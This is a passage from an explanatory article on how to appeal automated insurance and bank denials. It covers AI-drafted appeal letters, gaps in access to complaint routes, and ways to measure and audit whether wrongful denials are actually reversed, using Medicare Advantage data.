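For patients, the case for easier appeals is stronger. Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, had no chance of a cure without a liver transplant. Her insurer repeatedly refused to pay for it. She won with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, and received her new liver in May 2026. We can't tell from one case whether a letter written without AI would have worked.

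*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three AI models on 45 medical scenarios. The models' letters scored above 97% on average, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. However, the letters lacked several kinds of administrative detail that insurers need. At Duly, administrative errors caused most of the denials that were later overturned, so a letter with an excellent medical argument can still omit what the insurer was missing. The study didn't test whether the letters changed any insurer's decision.

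Bloomberg News analysed data from five large insurers and found that patients won about half of their appeals. Appeals that people file only because AI makes it easy may well be weaker. But if a doctor's review costs $100 and an uncorrected denial costs the patient $2,000, the extra appeals are worth reviewing as long as more than 5% succeed, a tenth of the current rate. This assumes that the insurer hires more reviewers as appeals increase. If it doesn't, the weak appeals will delay patients with strong cases.

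Insurers could also respond to patients' use of AI by using more AI themselves, and law professor Jennifer Oliva told PBS that she expects them to. In a 2024 survey cited by Mello and colleagues, 37% of large US health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group have filed patents on software that could write a request, deny it, appeal the denial and review the appeal. The filings don't show that the company uses the software.

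If both sides automate, an insurer could issue more denials because each one costs less to defend, and a patient could go through every stage of an appeal without a person reading her file. Mello and colleagues recommend limiting insurers' AI to straightforward approvals. For complex requests, they want a medical professional to assess the file without an AI summary that recommends denial. The same rule would suit appeals. Software could approve the obvious ones, which would shorten the queue for the rest, but only a person who has read the evidence should be able to refuse an appeal.

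Organisations can also make AI-written claims quicker to review. Australia's financial complaints authority asks people to keep complaints simple, because staff have to search long AI-written ones for the problem. On a short form, people could state which decision they dispute, which fact the organisation got wrong and what proves it. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people to disclose their use of AI and check that their documents are correct and relevant. Reviewers shouldn't hold that disclosure against anyone, since a person who writes poorly may have the strongest evidence. The Commission is testing early contact, with experienced staff aiming to reach both sides within 14 days. It reports that this settles many cases quickly, although hurried staff could talk someone out of a good claim.

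### Who gets left out

Measures against mass filing and fraud can also stop people who need help. The CFPB now requires anyone opening an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile number, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul Of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). This makes mass filing harder, but people without a mobile phone can't open an account. The CFPB also accepts complaints by phone and post, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), and those routes are now more important for people who can't pass the new check.

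Older people already seem to use the system less. People who identified themselves as 62 or older filed about 10% of complaints in 2025, according to Orrick (2026), although they make up roughly a fifth of the US population. Some probably didn't give their age, and others may have fewer credit problems, so the gap doesn't prove that the system shuts them out, but it is a reason for the CFPB to investigate. The agency plans guidance for people who complain on someone else's behalf, such as adults helping elderly parents.

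The Fair Work Commission is moving most of its dismissal cases online. About 73% of applicants already use its website, and it wants to get close to 99% and withdraw the paper forms. It will make exceptions for people who need another format because of a disability, but they have to know to ask for one. They might do that through a helpline, where the Commission is considering having an AI voice agent answer first. A person whose speech the agent can't understand might never reach the staff who could grant the exception.

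Any route that offers only one channel excludes some people. A phone-only route is hard for many deaf people and for workers who can't spend two hours on hold. An online-only route excludes people without a suitable device and many blind people whose screen-reading software doesn't work with the site. Routes that demand many documents, as US Bank's did, are hard for people who are homeless or have just left a violent partner.

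A person with limited English may misunderstand the notice, struggle on the phone, and then write a complaint that seems less convincing than it should. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether language affects how AI systems decide bank complaints. A bank can test its own reviewers and software by submitting the same invented complaint in fluent and in broken English and comparing the results.

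A second channel helps most when it works for people who can't use the first. Suppose 10% of customers can't use the phone line, 15% can't use the website, and 3% can't use either. Offering both cuts the excluded share from at least 10% to 3%. If the same people struggled with both, perhaps because neither was available in their language, the second channel would help far less. The remaining 3% need a branch or a person who can act for them, and because they are few, the bank can spend much more than 25 minutes on each.

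## Measuring whether wrong denials are actually reversed

A bank that has added a branch counter and hired more reviewers still has to check whether customers whose accounts it wrongly froze are getting their money back. Organisations usually already have an overturn rate, which is the share of challenged denials that they reverse. This rate can be high even when the appeal process is failing, because it leaves out everyone who never challenged a denial.

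*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reports that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers reversed 95% of the denials that patients or their providers appealed. An insurer could cite that figure as proof that its appeals work, even though only 18% of the denials were appealed.

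### Four measures

- Appeal rate = challenged denials / all denials
- Overturn rate = challenged denials that the organisation reverses / challenged denials
- Correction rate = wrongful denials that the organisation reverses in time / all wrongful denials, challenged or not
- Time to restored access = the moment the person gets the treatment or money − the moment of refusal

Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate gives the share of all denials that the organisation reverses. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports both rates for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column is the product of the two rates.

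| Type of care | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of all denials reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed fairly similar shares of all denials for skilled nursing and the other types of care. Skilled nursing appeals succeeded more than twice as often, but fewer patients appealed, so overturn rates alone overstate how much better the appeals process worked for skilled nursing.

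The correction rate is the measure that matters most to people who are wrongly denied. It is also the hardest to calculate, because the organisation has to know how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, and nobody has reviewed them.

A reversal also has to come in time. Skilled nursing appeals took six days on average to decide, and 17% took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The patient usually spends those days in a hospital bed. Longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury are associated with poorer recovery, according to the inspector general's findings quoted in Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. An organisation should therefore use the timing test to set its cutoff for "in time".

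Average restoration times mislead if they cover only people whose access was restored. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 patients, restores access to 20 of them after six days on average, and never restores it to the other 80. It can truthfully report an average of six days. A better report would give the share of all 100 who had access by day 3, day 7 and day 30.

### Estimating the correction rate for 2024

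Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. That makes about 380,500 reversals (4.1 million × 0.115 × 0.807), or 9.3% of all denials.

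About 3,628,500 denials went unappealed. If *q* is the share of those that were wrong, then

correction rate = 380,500 / (380,500 + 3,628,500*q*)

| Assumed value of *q* | Wrongful denials that nobody appealed | Correction rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | about 471,700 | about 45% |
| 80.7% | about 2,928,200 | about 11.5% |

The 13% comes from a federal audit of 2019 denials. The 80.7% rests on the assumption that people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did, in which case the correction rate equals the appeal rate. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Even on the lower figure, insurers left more than half of the wrongful denials in place.

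Besides a value for *q*, the formula assumes that every reversal corrected a wrongful denial and came in time, and that every denial the insurers upheld was right. It also counts partial reversals as full ones and leaves out patients whose clinics stopped asking for approval. These patients may account for part of the drop in treatment that the *JAMA* study of WISeR found.

The assumption about reversals is the weakest because, as KFF points out, a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked documents. At Duly Health and Care, administrative errors led to about 60% of reversals. If the same were true nationally, and none of those denials had been wrongful, only about 152,200 of the reversals would count as corrections. With *q* at 13%, the correction rate would then fall from 45% to 24%.

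A denial for missing paperwork is wrongful if the insurer overlooked a document it already had, such as a scan. If the clinic forgot to attach the scan, the insurer followed its rules, even though the patient needed the treatment. An organisation should count these cases separately, because better forms would fix clinics' omissions and better reviewing would fix insurers' oversights.

Insurers may also have tactical reasons to reverse denials on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial and then loses at the automatic outside review, its quality rating falls. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse the denials people contest and keep the savings from the rest. A high overturn rate would then be weak evidence of how many unappealed denials were wrong.

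### What the 2025 disclosures add and omit

Since March 2026, the federal prior authorization rule has required a wider group of insurers to publish approval and denial rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first figures, which cover 2025. The largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace.

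The share of appealed Medicare Advantage denials that were overturned was 80.7% in 2024 and 67% in 2025, but the two figures were calculated differently, so the drop is not evidence that insurers became stricter on appeal. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests, not urgent ones, and only the largest insurers, with 69% of enrolment. For 2025, KFF also weighted each insurer's percentage by its enrolment, whereas the 2024 figure is a share of all appeals.

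The choice of weighting alone can make a large difference to the average reversal rate. Suppose two hypothetical insurers have equal enrolment, and one reverses 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other reverses 40% of 1,000. Together they reverse 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65%. Real insurers' rates vary this much. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%.

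The gap in overturn rates between the three kinds of insurance is also hard to interpret. The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review pushes Medicare Advantage plans to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. Medicaid and marketplace plans lack that pressure, so their lower rates could mean their denials are sounder or their appeals are harder to win.

Nobody can repeat the correction-rate estimate with the new disclosures, because insurers don't have to publish the number of denials or appeals. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. The disclosures also leave out prescription drugs, the type of treatment and the reasons for each reversal. They include response times, with medians of about a day for standard requests, but only for the first decision, not the appeal.

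A rule proposed in 2026 would require the missing counts and add figures for drugs, but still wouldn't separate results by type of treatment. The inspector general has recommended that Medicare collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. Medicare had not yet done so, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

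Rankings based on such figures can reward the wrong behavior. Archelle Georgiou, a former chief medical officer of UnitedHealthcare, devised a "Friction Index" that gives extra weight to denials that insurers overturn on appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times. She is right that those patients waited needlessly, but an insurer could improve its score on that part of the index by upholding wrongful denials, which would be worse for patients.

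### The inspector general's audit

The 13% in the estimate comes from HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which is a good model for measuring a correction rate directly. The inspector general obtained a list of every denial that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Auditors drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and removed three that didn't qualify. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians judged whether patients needed the treatment. If a physician thought the treatment was needed, a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted the case.

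An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests had met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such limit.

The auditors estimated that the 15 insurers issued 1,631 wrongful denials that week and reversed 343 of them, about 21%, within three months. But the insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed.

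The 21% is a rough figure, because the sample contained only 33 wrongful denials (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). It may also be generous, since three months is a long time to wait for medical care. One reversal the auditors describe came five weeks after an insurer refused a scan for a patient with endometrial cancer.

The audit can also be used to check whether every reversal corrects a wrongful denial. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than eight in ten of those, so they reversed at least 6% of all denials. The auditors found that 2.8% of denials were both wrongful and reversed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the reversals went to people whose requests hadn't met the rules. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures cover different groups of insurers and the 2.8% could be as high as 5.7%, but it is consistent with Duly's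 experience.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that press coverage of the audit was misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That is a fair point about how often insurers wrongly refuse requests. If 13% of the remaining 5% were wrong, insurers wrongly refused about one request in 150. But a high approval rate doesn't help those patients get their refusals reversed.

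The auditors couldn't say whether some of the denials were improper, because Medicare officials told them that insurers could add their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, if these didn't contradict Medicare's rules. A later rule, in force for 2024, bars insurers from being stricter than traditional Medicare, so the share of wrongful denials may have fallen since the audit. But the panel mostly rechecked cases in which the first physician disagreed with the denial, so the audit was more likely to miss wrongful denials than to count proper ones as wrongful.

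The 13.3% figure also covers all denials, including those that patients appealed. Applying it to unappealed denials five years later, as the estimate does, is an educated guess.

### Replacing the guess with a random audit

An insurer or bank can measure *q* for itself by drawing a random sample of unchallenged denials and having independent reviewers decide each one again. If it wants a margin of error of *m* with 95% confidence, it needs about

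*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*²

cases. If *q* is around 13%, the sample sizes are:

| Margin of error | Denials to audit |
| --- | --- |
| ±5 percentage points | 174 |
| ±3 | 483 |
| ±2 | 1,087 |
| ±1 | 4,345 |

These sample sizes barely depend on the total number of denials, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A company with 40,000 unchallenged denials needs to audit nearly as many cases as one with four million. If the other assumptions held, an audit of 483 denials that found 13% wrong would put the correction rate in the 2024 estimate between about 40% and 51%, instead of between 11.5% and 45%.

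To test those assumptions, the organisation has to sample the challenged denials too. A hypothetical insurer issues 100,000 denials, has an overturn rate of 80%, and audits a few hundred cases from each group.

| Group | Denials | Share wrong, from the audit | Wrongful denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not challenged | 90,000 | 13% | 11,700 |
| Challenged and reversed | 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
| Challenged and upheld | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
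| Total | 100,000 | | 15,900 |

If 3,000 of the 4,000 real corrections came before serious harm, the correction rate is 3,000/15,900, or 19%.

The auditors should ask the person or the clinic for missing records, because the organisation's own file may lack evidence that the person was unable to submit. They also need to set a date after which reversals no longer count. Some insurers in the federal audit discovered their errors while preparing files for the inspector general and reversed the denials. The federal auditors rightly excluded these reversals, which might never have happened without the audit. In an internal audit, the organisation should reverse every wrongful denial it finds, but it shouldn't count those reversals as successes of its appeals process.

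### Testing the route itself

An audit can show that people aren't getting their denials reversed, but the organisation still has to find out why. One way is to have testers pose as refused customers, with invented files that clearly justify a reversal, and go through the whole route, starting from the notice as a real customer would. Some should begin on a Friday evening, and others should have no smartphone or speak limited English. Staff shouldn't know which cases are trials, and the organisation should schedule them so they don't delay real ones.

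If 60 trial cases all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Testers are also healthier and more persistent than many of the people they imitate. Failed trials are therefore more informative than successful ones.

The organisation can also trace where real people drop out, by combining its records with interviews of people whose wrongful denials turned up in the audit. Here are invented results for 1,000 wrongful denials across the six stages of a review:

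| Stage | People who got past it | People lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned of the refusal | 950 | 50 |
| Understood it | 800 | 150 |
| Reached someone who could deal with it | 400 | 400 |
| Supplied evidence | 320 | 80 |
| Got a decision in their favour | 300 | 20 |
| Had access restored in time | 240 | 60 |

The reviewers reversed 94% of the cases that reached them, but the correction rate was 24%. Perfect reviewers would help about 16 more people. Halving the number of people who fail to reach anyone would help about 120 more, if those who then got through did as well as the others who already do.

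Overall results can hide a group that does much worse. In the skilled nursing data, insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. According to LeadingAge, which represents nursing providers and pressed for the investigation, some insurers argued that these residents could get therapy in their own nursing homes or were too ill to benefit from daily sessions. Those reasons may be sound for some residents, and an audit of residents' denials would show how often. The audit would need to sample residents separately. If they made up 5% of a general sample of 483, it would include only about 24 of them, and the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

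To measure disagreement among reviewers, the organisation can give the same files to two people who don't see each other's answers. Raw agreement is a flattering measure. Two reviewers who each reversed 80% of cases at random would still agree 68% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 85% of files, kappa is 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Results can also depend on which organisation reviews the file, which is a problem too. Overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% among the insurers that the HHS OIG studied, and differences among their patients alone would hardly explain that range.

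Repeat errors are wrongful denials whose cause the organisation had already seen and could have fixed. Insurers overturned 97% of appealed skilled nursing denials issued by the contractor naviHealth, which handled half of all requests. If the same mistakes caused many of those reversals, naviHealth's reviewers weren't learning from them. To find out, someone has to record why each denial was overturned. According to Connole, Yaver proposes requiring an explanation with every reversal, to distinguish denials that were wrong from the start from those caused by a billing code or a change in the patient's condition.

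Investigating one wrongful denial can reveal a fault that may have affected many other claims. In the federal audit, which also covered refusals to pay for completed treatment, an insurer found that its software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider. The insurer told the auditors that the same fault might have affected 163 more claims.

### When to suspend the gate

An organisation should decide which results will suspend a gate before it sees any, because managers can always find a reason to wait for more data. It should also give the decision to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the gate. These triggers are suggestions, not tested thresholds.

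| Result | What to suspend |
| --- | --- |
| Slow cases, such as the 95th percentile, take longer than the time to serious harm | Automatic refusals of anything essential |
| Trial cases repeatedly get stuck at the same stage | All automatic refusals that depend on that route |
| One fault causes many wrongful denials | The rule or data source responsible |
| A group has a much lower correction rate, and nobody can justify the gap | Automatic refusals for cases like theirs |
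| The gate's uncorrected errors cost more than its correct refusals save | The whole gate |

For the last trigger, let *w* be the share of denials that are wrong, *k* the correction rate, *h* the harm from an uncorrected wrongful denial and *b* the benefit of a correct one. If we ignore the cost of running the gate and the harm from delays, it does more harm than good when

*w*(1 − *k*)*h* > (1 − *w*)*b*

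With *w* at 13% and *k* at 25%, the gate is harmful when *h* is more than about nine times *b*. If each correct denial saves $1,000, that means an uncorrected wrongful denial costs the patient more than about $8,900. A missed MRI for a sore back may cost less than that, while a missed cancer scan could cost far more, so an insurer may have to suspend a gate for one treatment and keep it for another.

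Audit results come with a margin of error, so the organisation also has to decide how to act when they are inconclusive. It should suspend automatic refusals of insulin unless the whole confidence interval is in the safe range, but for credit-limit increases it can reasonably wait to suspend them until the whole interval is in the harmful range.

A high overturn rate is a good reason to start an audit, but it shouldn't automatically suspend a gate. If it did, managers could avoid suspension by telling reviewers to uphold more denials.

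An organisation that suspends a gate can still refuse some cases. It can have a person check each proposed refusal first, or keep automatic refusals only for cases where a mistaken approval would do the most harm.

Before switching automatic refusals back on, the organisation should rerun the failed trial cases and reopen earlier denials that had the same cause. Most people affected never complained, so the organisation will have to contact them.
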